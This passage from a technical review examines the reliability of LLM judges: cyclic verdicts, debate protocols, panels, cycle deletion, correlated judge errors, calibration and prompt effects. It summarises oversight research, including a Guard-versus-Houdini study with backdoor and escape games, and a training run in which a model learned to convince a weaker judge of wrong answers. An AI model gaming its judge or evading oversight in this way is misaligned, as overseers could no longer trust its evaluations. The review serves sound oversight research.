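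The proof treats human judgment as a fixed function, so the same question always has the same answer. A judge that changes its verdict when two answers swap places breaks this assumption, unless the protocol makes their order part of the question. Verdicts that form a cycle are compatible with the assumption, but they may leave the debate with no best answer. The claim that A is the best of three answers divides into "A beats B" and "A beats C". If the judge's verdicts on the three form a cycle, no answer beats both of the others, and an honest prover would have to argue that none of them is best.

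### Oversight measured in Elo ratings

Researchers can also build transitivity into their measures of oversight. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied games between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. One game was debate, with the judge as the Guard. The others were the party game Mafia, detecting backdoors in code, and a role-played escape attempt. Each model received one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The standard Elo formula gives the Guard's chance of winning from the difference between its Guard rating and its opponent's Houdini rating.

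They then used the fitted trends to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, and every step must succeed. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape attempt. Debate's rate isn't directly comparable with the others, because a judge that guesses wins half of all debates, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games.

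The formula implies that if one Guard does better than another against one Houdini, it also does better against every other Houdini. This may not be true if the Guards have different strengths. Suppose Guard 1 wins 70% of games against Houdini X and 40% against Houdini Y, while Guard 2 wins 50% and 60%. The best-fitting ratings make the two Guards equal and predict that each wins 60% against X and 50% against Y. A developer who looked only at the ratings would see no reason to prefer either Guard, even though Guard 1's win rate is 20 percentage points higher against X and Guard 2's is 20 points higher against Y.

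Such errors compound over a chain. If three steps each succeed 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 51% of the time, but if one step actually succeeds only 60% of the time, the overall rate falls to 38%. Engels and colleagues compared several curves for how oversight skill rises with general ability, but this comparison takes the Elo ratings as given. Comparing each pair's observed win rate with the rate the Elo formula predicts would test more directly whether a single scale fits.

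### How accurate debate judges are

In early experiments, debate helped most when the debaters knew something that the judge didn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters argued about a story that the judge couldn't read. Model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without the debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images. On every task, debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for a randomly assigned answer. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

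More recent work suggests when debate helps in that harder setting. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve coding problems or logic puzzles and a second model, the critic, agree or disagree with each solution. The critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five model combinations and made no difference in the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

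*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the researchers swapped the order of the arguments to reduce position bias. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Human judges improved from 41% to 58%. They started low because, by design, about half of them began with a false belief about the topic.

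Debate may also not be the best way to use two strong models. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a protocol in which the models worked together to resolve their disagreement outperformed debate in 10 of 12 conditions. The weakest judges benefited most consistently, while debate worked better for stronger ones.

Debate can also make a judge harder to exploit during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model gradually learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words because the critic otherwise wrote longer and longer ones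 and won almost every time. Tests for cycles can miss a consistent bias like this one.

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that tested whether debate judges' verdicts are transitive. Most of these designs couldn't show a cycle. Carro and colleagues gave the judge two statements per question, while Elasky and colleagues and the DeepMind researchers asked the judge whether a single answer was correct. A test would need at least three candidate answers to each question, with a debate for every pair in both speaking orders. It would also need several debates per pair, because a single badly argued debate could produce a cycle.

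### Rules judged alone and together

A judge's verdicts can contradict each other even when it never compares two answers. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six judges whether AI responses broke any of 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models. The judges saw each rule alone in one test and all the rules together in another. A response that breaks one rule also breaks the rule set, so the two tests should agree.

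Judges often reach different verdicts when they are given rules one at a time than when they are given them together. In one case, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57 rules. Across 500 scenarios, the verdicts from the two methods differed in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57, depending on the judge.

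Part of this growth occurs because longer lists give a judge more chances to make an error. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time when it checks a single rule, and these errors are independent, it will report at least one violation for 44% of harmless responses when it checks 57 rules. But nearly all the significant shifts were towards more lenient judgments of the same rule when it appeared in a longer list, and random errors alone would not produce such a consistent pattern. For example, all six judges were less likely to find violations of a rule against pursuing goals other than those the model was given when that rule appeared in a longer list.

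The judges interpreted the individual rules differently when they saw them together. Liao and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the judges were bad at combining verdicts. When the judges had to state a verdict on every rule before their overall verdict, the overall verdict almost always matched the rule verdicts in the same response.

This doesn't show which interpretation is right. A judge may miss violations when given a long list of rules, or flag violations that aren't there when given only one. Other rules can also legitimately affect how one rule is interpreted, as when courts read a law as a whole. In another case reported by Liao and colleagues, an assistant told a user who felt "buzzed" to take over driving from someone who was drunker. GPT-OSS-120B labelled this as possibly encouraging illegal behaviour when given that rule alone, but as safe advice when given the full set.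 A rule about preventing harm might support the second reading, though the user would still be driving after drinking.

Liao and colleagues tested ways to make judges' overall verdicts consistent with their verdicts on individual rules. Requiring a verdict on every rule reduced the inconsistency for three judges but increased it for two. Training Gemma-4-31B to make its overall verdicts agree with its rule verdicts worked better, reducing its inconsistency rate from 70.9% to 37.5%. The training changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its rule verdicts. Liao and colleagues note that training the rule verdicts to agree with the overall verdicts would be equally valid, so the developer has to choose which verdicts to trust.

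The third remedy was to rewrite the rules. One model revised them while another searched for ambiguous cases, and the two best versions added explicit priorities and exceptions. These versions removed the judge's inconsistencies on 17.8% and 21.4% of all test scenarios and introduced new ones on about 4%. Nobody has tested whether a judge made more consistent in this way produces better-trained models. Developers often train models with a judge that checks one rule at a time, so a monitor that reads the whole rule set may approve responses that the training judge would have penalised.

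## Whether panels and majority votes remove the cycles

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to show each pair of answers to several judges and follow the majority. Suppose three judges each pick the worse answer 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two judges are wrong, which happens in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of comparisons. By the formula e(1 − e) for error rate e, the cycle rate falls from 9% for a single judge to 2.7% for the panel.

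If the three judges always make the same errors, a majority vote leaves the cycle rate at 9%. Real panels fall between this case and fully independent errors. If the judges all give the same verdict on half of the pairs and err independently on the rest, the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time and the cycle rate is 6%.

Even when judges' errors are independent, a majority vote can produce more cycles than a single judge. In 1785, the mathematician Condorcet showed that adding independent voters makes a majority more accurate if each voter is right more than half the time, but less accurate if each is right less than half the time. Suppose answer A is better than B and B is better than C. Each judge gets each of those pairs right 90% of the time, but prefers C to A 60% of the time because C is so fluent. A single judge then produces a cycle 49% of the time, and a panel of three independent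 judges does so 61% of the time.

### Condorcet's paradox

A panel can produce a cycle even if none of its members does, a result known as Condorcet's paradox. Suppose one judge ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. The majority then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two votes to one. The earlier example used these same three rankings as latent orderings within one model.

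If three judges rank three answers at random, the majority preference is cyclic 5.6% of the time. There are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle arises only if the judges hold the three rankings above, one each, or the reverses of those three. Each set of three can be divided among the judges in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle. With a very large number of judges, the rate rises to about 8.8%. Real judges should produce such cycles less often, because their rankings agree more than random ones do.

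In 1953, David McGarvey proved that coherent judges can produce any pattern of majority verdicts. To make A beat B without affecting any other pair, we add two judges. One ranks A first, B second and the remaining answers below them in some order. The other ranks the remaining answers first, in the opposite order, then A, then B. Both prefer A to B, and their votes cancel out on every other pair. Repeating this for each pair takes at most n(n − 1) judges for n answers, or six for three answers. A cyclic majority is therefore not evidence that any judge is incoherent.

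The size of the majorities is more informative. A coherent judge can support at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle, so nine coherent judges cast at most 18 votes for them, and at least one verdict gets no more than six. If all three verdicts get seven votes, the total is 21, so at least three judges must hold that cycle themselves. If an evaluator records a verdict only when more than two thirds of the panel agree, and a tie otherwise, coherent judges will never produce a strict cycle of three, although the ties may still contradict other verdicts.

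A majority vote can remove cycles that come from independent mistakes by individual judges, but not a cycle that most of the judges share. It can also create a cycle when no judge's own ranking contains one, if the judges rank the answers differently. Judges with similar rankings rarely create cycles, but they also correct few of each other's mistakes.

### Panels and discussions in Sage

Feng and colleagues tested two panels of three judges on Sage. The stronger panel was Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and the weaker was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. The panels had 2% to 13% fewer order flips than their best members, and 2% to 15% fewer verdicts that would have to change to form a ranking. The table also gives the average for each panel's three members and the excess, the part of the second measure that flips can't explain.

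| Panel and question set | Instability, best member | Instability, average member | Instability, panel | Excess, best member | Excess, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, easy | 0.072 | 0.086 | 0.067 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Stronger, hard | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.245 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Weaker, easy | 0.133 | 0.152 | 0.116 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Weaker, hard | 0.415 | 0.459 | 0.400 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

A panel costs three times as much as its best member and is only slightly more stable, with a smaller gain on the hard set. Panels help more when the evaluator doesn't know which member is best, since they flipped 13% to 24% less often than their average member. Their effect on contradictions other than flips is unclear, because on the hard set the excess fell for the stronger panel but rose for the weaker one.

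The gains may be small partly because a single unstable judge can flip the panel's verdict. In a panel of three, if one judge picks A in both orders and another picks B in both orders, the third decides the result. If the third picks whichever answer comes first, so does the panel. This should happen most often on near-ties, where judges are most likely to disagree.

Feng and colleagues also tested ChatEval, in which several copies of one model play different roles, such as critic, psychologist and scientist, and discuss the two answers before reaching a verdict. Its developers describe this as debate, but the participants are the judges themselves, unlike in the previous section. Discussion reduced consistency in six of eight tests. With Qwen3-4B, instability rose from 0.129 to 0.334 on the easy set and from 0.386 to 0.651 on the hard set. Instability stayed above the level of a single judge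 when the discussion was shortened to one round, when a member of the public replaced the psychologist, or when everyone spoke at once.

Both improvements were for Qwen3-30B on the hard set, where instability fell from 0.649 to 0.518. But the same model scored 0.413 there in the main test, so the improvement may be due more to an unusually poor baseline than to the discussion.

### Merging verdicts and deleting cycles

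If a vote leaves some cycles, an evaluator can remove them afterwards. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, propose a method called PGED that does both. It treats each answer as a point and each verdict as an arrow from the winner to the loser, then works in four steps:

1. Several judges compare every pair of answers.
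2. For each pair, the method adds up the judges' verdicts and draws one arrow, whose weight is the number of votes for the winner minus the number for the loser.
3. It deletes arrows until no cycles remain, keeping the total weight of the deleted arrows as small as it can.
4. It ranks each answer by how many others can be reached from it by following the remaining arrows.

For example, suppose three judges all prefer A to B and B to C, but two of them prefer C to A. The arrows have weights of 3, 3 and 1. The method deletes the arrow from C to A, which leaves the ranking A, B, C. A minimum feedback arc set is the lightest set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle. No known method finds this set quickly for every large set of answers, so PGED uses an approximation.

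An earlier version of the paper, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024), proves that the method recovers the true verdicts if there are enough judges. The proof assumes that each judge reverses each true verdict independently with a probability below one half. If N judges each err with probability ½ − ε, and the n answers have a strict ranking, the chance of keeping every true verdict is at least

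1 − n(n − 1) exp(−Nε²/2)

For ten answers and judges that err 10% of the time, the formula requires 94 judges to guarantee a 95% chance that the majority gets all 45 pairs right. For three judges, it gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing, but the actual chance is about 28%.

In the main experiment, Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question in five benchmarks, and three small judges (Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B) chose the best one. The table shows the average benchmark score of the chosen answers.

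| Method of choosing | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best single small judge | 52.7 |
| Most votes from the three small judges | 53.7 |
| PGED without deleting cycles | 54.9 |
| PGED | 56.1 |
| Qwen2-72B as the only judge | 53.1 |
| Qwen2-72B as the only judge, cycles deleted | 55.0 |

Deleting cycles raised the average score by 1.2 points for the panel and by 0.9 to 2.0 points for single judges. The panel of three small judges beat the much larger single judge by 3 points when only the panel had its cycles deleted, but by 1 point when both did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, deleting cycles raised the panel's score from 69.25 to 70.73, a difference of two or three problems.

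Hu and colleagues also used the method to rank 30 models. Deleting cycles raised the correlation with AlpacaEval's ranking from 70.7% to 72.5%. But AlpacaEval's ranking also comes from a model judge, so the correlation measures agreement with another judge, not with people.

### Why repair may not improve accuracy

Gupta and Kumar tested whether removing cycles brings a judge's ranking closer to people's. They ranked eight summary systems by coherence, using each judge's verdicts on 30 articles. One ranking used win rates. For another, they reversed the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle, and they computed this minimum exactly. The table converts their correlations into the number of pairs of systems, out of 28, that each ranking put in the same order as the human ratings. Guessing would get 14 right on average.

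| Judge | By win rate | After removing cycles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24 | 23 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22 | 23 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 15 | 15 |

The repair corrected one pair for Llama, made one wrong for GPT-4o-mini, and changed nothing for the other two models. Gupta and Kumar explain that the cycles were too rare, and too concentrated in a few articles, for removing them to affect the overall ranking.

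A more basic problem with repair is that breaking a cycle doesn't reveal which verdict was wrong. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and the judge's only mistake is to prefer C to A. Reversing any one of the three verdicts removes the cycle. Reversing that mistaken verdict gives a perfect ranking, but reversing either of the others gives a ranking with only one pair in the right order. Reversing a verdict at random therefore leaves 1⅔ correct verdicts on average, fewer than the 2 before the repair.

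Repair works better when a mistake contradicts many other verdicts. In the earlier example of a judge that confuses only the first and last of eight summaries, reversing that one verdict removes all six cycles. But most mistakes are on near-ties, where there is less evidence about which verdict to change.

Several judges can supply some of that evidence, since a 2–1 verdict is more likely to be wrong than a unanimous one. This may be why deleting cycles helped Hu and colleagues, although it also helped when they used a single judge. The tasks also differed. Hu and colleagues chose one of ten answers to each question, so a cycle near the top could change the choice, whereas Gupta and Kumar combined 30 articles, which already averages out most cycles.

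The limits of removing cycles are clearest with Mistral, which had more cycles than any other judge. Its ranking was close to random when measured against human judgments, and removing the cycles didn't bring it any closer to them. Gupta and Kumar suggest using cycles to identify articles that a person should check, instead of correcting the verdicts automatically.

### Weighting judges by reliability

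Another approach is to keep every verdict but give more weight to reliable judges. The jury model in *Who can we trust?*, called BT-σ, extends the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge k its own number, σ_k:

P_k(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)/σ_k))

Here s_i and s_j are the two answers' scores, which are the same for all judges. If the scores differ by 1, a judge with a σ of 0.5 should prefer the better answer 88% of the time, and a judge with a σ of 2 only 62% of the time. The method estimates the scores and the σ values together from the judges' preference probabilities, averaged over both orders of presentation, and needs no human labels.

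The researchers found that this ranked machine-written texts better than a plain average of the judges' probabilities. Judges with more cycles also tended to have higher σ values. That makes sense because no set of scores can fit a cycle, so the model treats a cyclic judge's verdicts as depending weakly on quality.

However, σ measures how strongly a judge's verdicts follow the panel's common ranking, not how accurate they are. A cautious judge that always favors the better answer, but with a probability only slightly above one half, gets a high σ. If most judges prefer long answers, the common ranking will reflect length, and the judge with the strongest bias toward length may get the lowest σ.

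### Judges that make the same mistakes

The case for panels depends on how similar the judges' mistakes are. Researchers often express this as an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The result is the number of independent judges whose average vote would vary as little as the panel's. The result approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows, so if ρ is 0.4, even an unlimited number of judges is equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones.

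*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether nine models from seven families could decide if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. On the main dataset, the correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

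The panel was 72.0% accurate, while its best member was 71.8% accurate. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their error patterns, made up at most 11% of the shortfall from what independent judges would achieve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern when judges graded work against written criteria. The median of three language models never beat the most accurate individual judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. Both comparisons somewhat favour the single judge, because the best judge was chosen using the same items it was tested on.

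A panel can be useful even when its effective number of judges is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts checked product labels for online shops. They were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel outperformed every member. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt.

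The best models from different companies may still make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs from RewardBench. Their average accuracy was 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Three independent judges with that accuracy would have reached about 98% by majority vote, but this panel reached 93.3%.

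Some of this correlation may come from the benchmark rather than the judges. If a reference label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. Suppose 4% of labels are wrong and each judge independently errs 4% of the time. Each judge would score about 92%, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation for a panel of weaker judges, but those judges made many errors of their own, so a few bad labels mattered less.

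Adding five small open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier models doubled its effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. The panel's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the three-model panel's 93.3%. Diversity helps less when the added judges are much weaker.

Ignoring correlation can also make a small difference between two systems look significant. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs and had ten judges vote on each. In 28% of the samples from one category, a test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference, while a test that counted each pair only once did not. Evaluators should therefore calculate confidence intervals from the number of questions, not the number of votes.

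### Modelling the correlation

Kohli's result suggests that better weighting can't do much, but Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (August 2026) describes a weighting method that improved accuracy substantially. The method uses only the votes to estimate how reliable each judge is and which pairs of judges agree more often than their reliability would explain. It then gives redundant votes less weight. The estimates come from an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose parts influence one another.

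With ten judges and no randomness in their output, the best version of the method compared with simpler votes as follows.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Modelling dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a retrieved text relevant? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is a text toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is a summary good? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

The method can also use patterns of agreement as evidence. Balasubramanian's *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives an example in which two judges tend to agree when the correct label is 0 and disagree when it is 1. Their agreement is evidence for 0, even if both voted for 1. A majority vote ignores this, and so do the methods Kohli tested, which treat the judges' errors as independent once the correct label is known. This may explain part of the difference in results, though the tasks and judges also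 differed.

Without trusted labels, however, no method can distinguish a truth that all the judges recognise from a mistake they all make, because the votes are the same in both cases. A more complicated rule can also give worse results. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose between majority voting and rules that discount related judges, using 100 human-labelled examples from each new dataset. On all eight datasets about factual accuracy, it chose the plain majority or an equivalent rule.

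These studies measure accuracy on separate items, so they don't show directly how often panels produce cycles. But the same correlations limit how far a panel can reduce cycles. If each of three judges errs 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the simple model at the start of this section gives the panel a cycle rate of 6.4%, compared with 9% for one judge and 2.7% for a panel of three independent judges.

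### Asking the same judge again

A cheaper panel runs one judge repeatedly with randomness left on. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a single run matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. The first few repeats helped most, and the paper recommends at least 10 to 20 repeats when an evaluator needs high confidence.

Repeating a comparison more times makes the majority more likely to match the judge's most probable verdict, whether or not that verdict is right. This gradually removes cycles if the most probable verdicts form a ranking, but makes cycles more frequent if those verdicts themselves form a cycle. For example, suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 60% each. Its verdicts form a cycle 28% of the time with single calls, and 44% of the time when each verdict is the majority of 11 calls.

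MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses repeated runs to reduce false alarms. Its judges check one response at a time for faults such as factual errors or excessive praise, so they make no comparisons and can't produce cycles. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how false alarms had overwhelmed the staff who reviewed them. The company responded by running most judges three to five times and raising an alarm only if every run found a fault. It also rewrote the judges' instructions and chose a model separately for each type of fault.

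On 2,482 test cases, false alarms fell from 3,978 to 45, and the share of alarms that were justified rose from 0.6% to 49%. Most of the improvement probably came from the new instructions, because increasing only the number of runs, from one to three, reduced alarms from three of the judges by about 40% on average. The other 60% recurred in all three runs, so most of these judges' alarms were not random errors that repetition could remove.

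Requiring unanimity also makes it easier to miss real faults. If a judge detects a fault in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, three runs will all detect it 73% of the time and five runs 59% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues checked for this with 570 deliberately obvious failures, and the new system caught every one. They did not measure how many subtler faults it misses, and they warn against using the same rule for moderation that has to stop harmful content immediately.

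## Whether calibration, scoring and rubrics remove the cycles

Without adding judges, an evaluator can use a judge's probabilities or scores instead of its bare verdicts, or change its prompt. A developer can also retrain the judge. Several of these changes sharply reduce the number of recorded contradictions. Much of the reduction seems to come from how the changes treat near-ties, and there is less evidence that they make judges more accurate.

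### Calibrated probabilities

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers it gives a 70% chance of being better, about 70% should be better. Checking calibration requires a reference, such as human verdicts. An evaluator can use a judge's probabilities without a reference, as Xu and colleagues did when they averaged them over both orders, but that does not make the probabilities calibrated.

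Recalibration usually means adjusting each probability with a correction curve. For an overconfident judge, the curve might turn 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.1 into 0.3. If the curve always rises and leaves 0.5 unchanged, no probability crosses 0.5, so every verdict stays the same and every cycle remains.

A perfectly calibrated judge can still produce cycles. Suppose a judge concludes that the true ranking of three answers is A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B, each with a probability of 1/3, and that over many such questions each ranking is true a third of the time. A ranks above B in two of the three rankings, as does B above C and C above A, so each of these preferences gets a probability of 2/3. These probabilities are calibrated and come from one consistent set of beliefs, but if the evaluator converts each into a verdict, the verdicts form a cycle.

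Calibration limits how confident a judge can be in a cycle. If a true ranking exists, at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle are right. A judge that is 90% sure of every verdict in its cycles is therefore overconfident about those verdicts by at least 23 percentage points, even if it is well calibrated over all pairs.

### Expected scores and summed probabilities

TrustJudge, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, uses a judge's probabilities without recalibrating them. It needs no extra training. For scores, it has four steps:

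1. The judge scores an answer from 1 to 100 instead of from 1 to 5.
2. The evaluator reads the probability of every possible score, not just the most probable one.
3. The evaluator rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, because the model also gives some probability to words that are not scores.
4. The evaluator averages the scores, weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result to the original scale.

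In a five-point example from the paper, a judge gave a travel blog post a 62% chance of a 3 and a 38% chance of a 4. The most probable score is 3, but the expected score is 3.38. A post with a 95% chance of a 3 and a 5% chance of a 4 would also get a 3, but its expected score would be 3.05. (The published formula exponentiates the probabilities themselves, which would pull 3.38 down to 3.07. The accompanying text refers to logits, which give 3.38.)

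For pairwise verdicts, the evaluator asks about each pair in both orders and adds up the two probabilities of each outcome. Suppose the judge gives these probabilities:

| Order | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| B first | 35% | 10% | 55% |
| Sum | 95 | 20 | 85 |

The usual method would record a tie because the judge favours whichever answer comes first, but TrustJudge records a win for A. Its sums are the same whichever order is run first, so order flips disappear from the record even though the judge is as sensitive to position as before.

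The table compares TrustJudge with a baseline that uses whole-number scores and treats flips as ties. It gives contradictions as the percentage of five-answer sets that contain at least one, and conflicts as the percentage of pairs on which the judge's scores and choices disagree. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs on which the verdict matches a human-checked reference.

| Judge | Contradictions | Conflicts | Accuracy |
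|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.69 → 17.76 | 36.65 → 29.15 | 72.06 → 78.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.03 → 8.46 | 29.73 → 23.75 | 75.67 → 81.68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.22 → 4.40 | 23.32 → 14.89 | 80.42 → 81.61 |
| GPT-4o | 24.33 → 6.01 | 27.95 → 22.60 | 78.67 → 81.51 |

Breaking ties could account for most of the fall in contradictions. Suppose the baseline ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. If the evaluator broke both ties by tossing a coin, a cycle would result only if B beat A and C beat B, which has a one-in-four chance. Coin tosses would therefore remove three quarters of these contradictions. TrustJudge removed 68% to 77% of the contradictory sets of five, and 73% to 81% of the contradictory sets of four.

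This comparison is rough because coin tosses would remove only half of the contradictions that contain one tie and would create new cycles among answers that all tie with one another. The judge's probabilities should also do better than coin tosses, since averaging over both orders cancels a constant position bias. Random tie-breaking would be the natural control, but Wang and colleagues do not report it.

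Ties also affect the accuracy figures, because a tie counts as wrong when the reference has a winner. If the baseline had tied 2.4% of pairs, breaking those ties by coin toss would have raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 1.2 points, its entire gain. Explaining the 3-billion-parameter model's gain of 6.9 points the same way would require ties on 13.7% of pairs.

Wang and colleagues also tested expected scores in training. They used a judge's scores to select preferred and rejected answers, then trained two small models on those pairs. The models' win rates on AlpacaEval were 3.2 and 3.7 percentage points higher with expected scores than with five-point scores. The gains were 1.4 and 1.7 points when answer length was controlled for, so part of the improvement probably came from longer answers.

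### One score per answer

Giving each answer a fixed score rules out cycles even if the scores are random, so the absence of cycles is not evidence of the judge's quality. The judge's inconsistency can instead show up as disagreement between its scores and its direct comparisons.

Feng and colleagues measured this disagreement on Sage. They had thirteen judges score each answer twice, averaged the two scores, and checked whether the higher-scoring answer also won the direct comparison. Depending on the judge, it did in 46% to 78% of cases on the easy set and 20% to 42% on the hard set, where one model had written all the answers. GPT-5-Chat had the highest rate on both sets, at 77.7% and 41.5%.

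Reversals alone probably can't explain such low rates. If a judge's scores and choices were unrelated and neither produced ties, they would agree half the time. The figures for the hard set suggest that many answers received equal scores or that many comparisons ended in ties. In that case, scoring avoids cycles on the hard set partly by leaving many answers unranked.

Feng and colleagues suggest that judges lack a well-calibrated internal scale, and that a direct comparison gives them something to measure against. How stable a judge's direct comparisons were did not predict how often they agreed with its scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its choice least often when the order of the answers changed, and its comparisons agreed with its scores in 32.5% of hard cases. Llama-3.1-8B changed its choice most often, and its comparisons agreed with its scores in 40.3% of hard cases.

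A finer scale produces fewer equal scores, but the scores still sometimes conflict with the judge's pairwise choices. Even with TrustJudge, Llama-3.1-70B's scores and choices disagreed on about one pair in seven. An evaluator who needs a ranking can still reasonably use scores, especially since GPT-4o was only slightly less accurate on RewardBench when it scored responses separately.

### Changing the prompt

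Besides the checklist and reasoning prompts described earlier, Xu and colleagues tested prompts that let GPT-4-Turbo declare a tie. The table shows the results of all six prompts on the 805 instructions for their closest trio. An instruction is stable if swapping the order of the answers changed none of the judge's three preferences. The last two columns count instructions with contradictory preferences, with and without the tie band for near-even probabilities.

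| Prompt | Stable | Contradictory, tie band | Contradictory, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict with checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning with checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning with tie option | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning with checklist and tie option | 181 | 193 | 139 |

The checklist helped slightly at best, and reasoning more than doubled the contradictions. Xu and colleagues blame hidden criteria, but the effect of reasoning on probabilities may also contribute. A judge that has just argued for one answer will usually choose it with near certainty. If its argument changes with the order of the answers, the probabilities it gives one of them might be 0.99 and 0.01, which average to a tie. Without reasoning, they might be 0.8 and 0.3, which average to 0.55 and still favour that answer. Reasoning may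 therefore remove the graded preferences that TrustJudge relies on.

The tie option slightly reduced contradictions when we counted with the tie band, but nearly doubled them when we counted without it. Part of that increase follows from the counting method, because when a judge declares a tie in both orders, the pair stays tied even without the band.

Zarei and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They had four judges compare summaries separately on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, with the article placed either before or after the summaries. They then added an "Equal" option, a reflection step in which the judge analyses the summaries before comparing them, or both. Adding both reduced order disagreement by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations of judge and layout. For GPT-4o-mini with the summaries first, the rate fell from 82.2% with neither to 61.1% with Equal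 alone, 63.2% with reflection alone, and 36.4% with both.

Zarei and colleagues measured order disagreement, which concerns two verdicts on the same pair, so a judge that answers "Equal" both times counts as consistent. Xu and colleagues measured contradictions across three pairs. A judge with no order disagreement can still contradict itself in this way, for example by tying A with B and B with C but preferring A to C. Zarei and colleagues checked for cycles only when the judge had to pick a winner, so their results don't show whether the Equal option and reflection reduce contradictions across pairs.

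The studies mostly agree where they overlap. When Zarei and colleagues asked for one overall verdict and simply added the Equal option, order disagreement rose in six of eight settings. In Xu and colleagues' test, adding a tie option to the reasoning prompt cut the number of stable instructions from 301 to 210.

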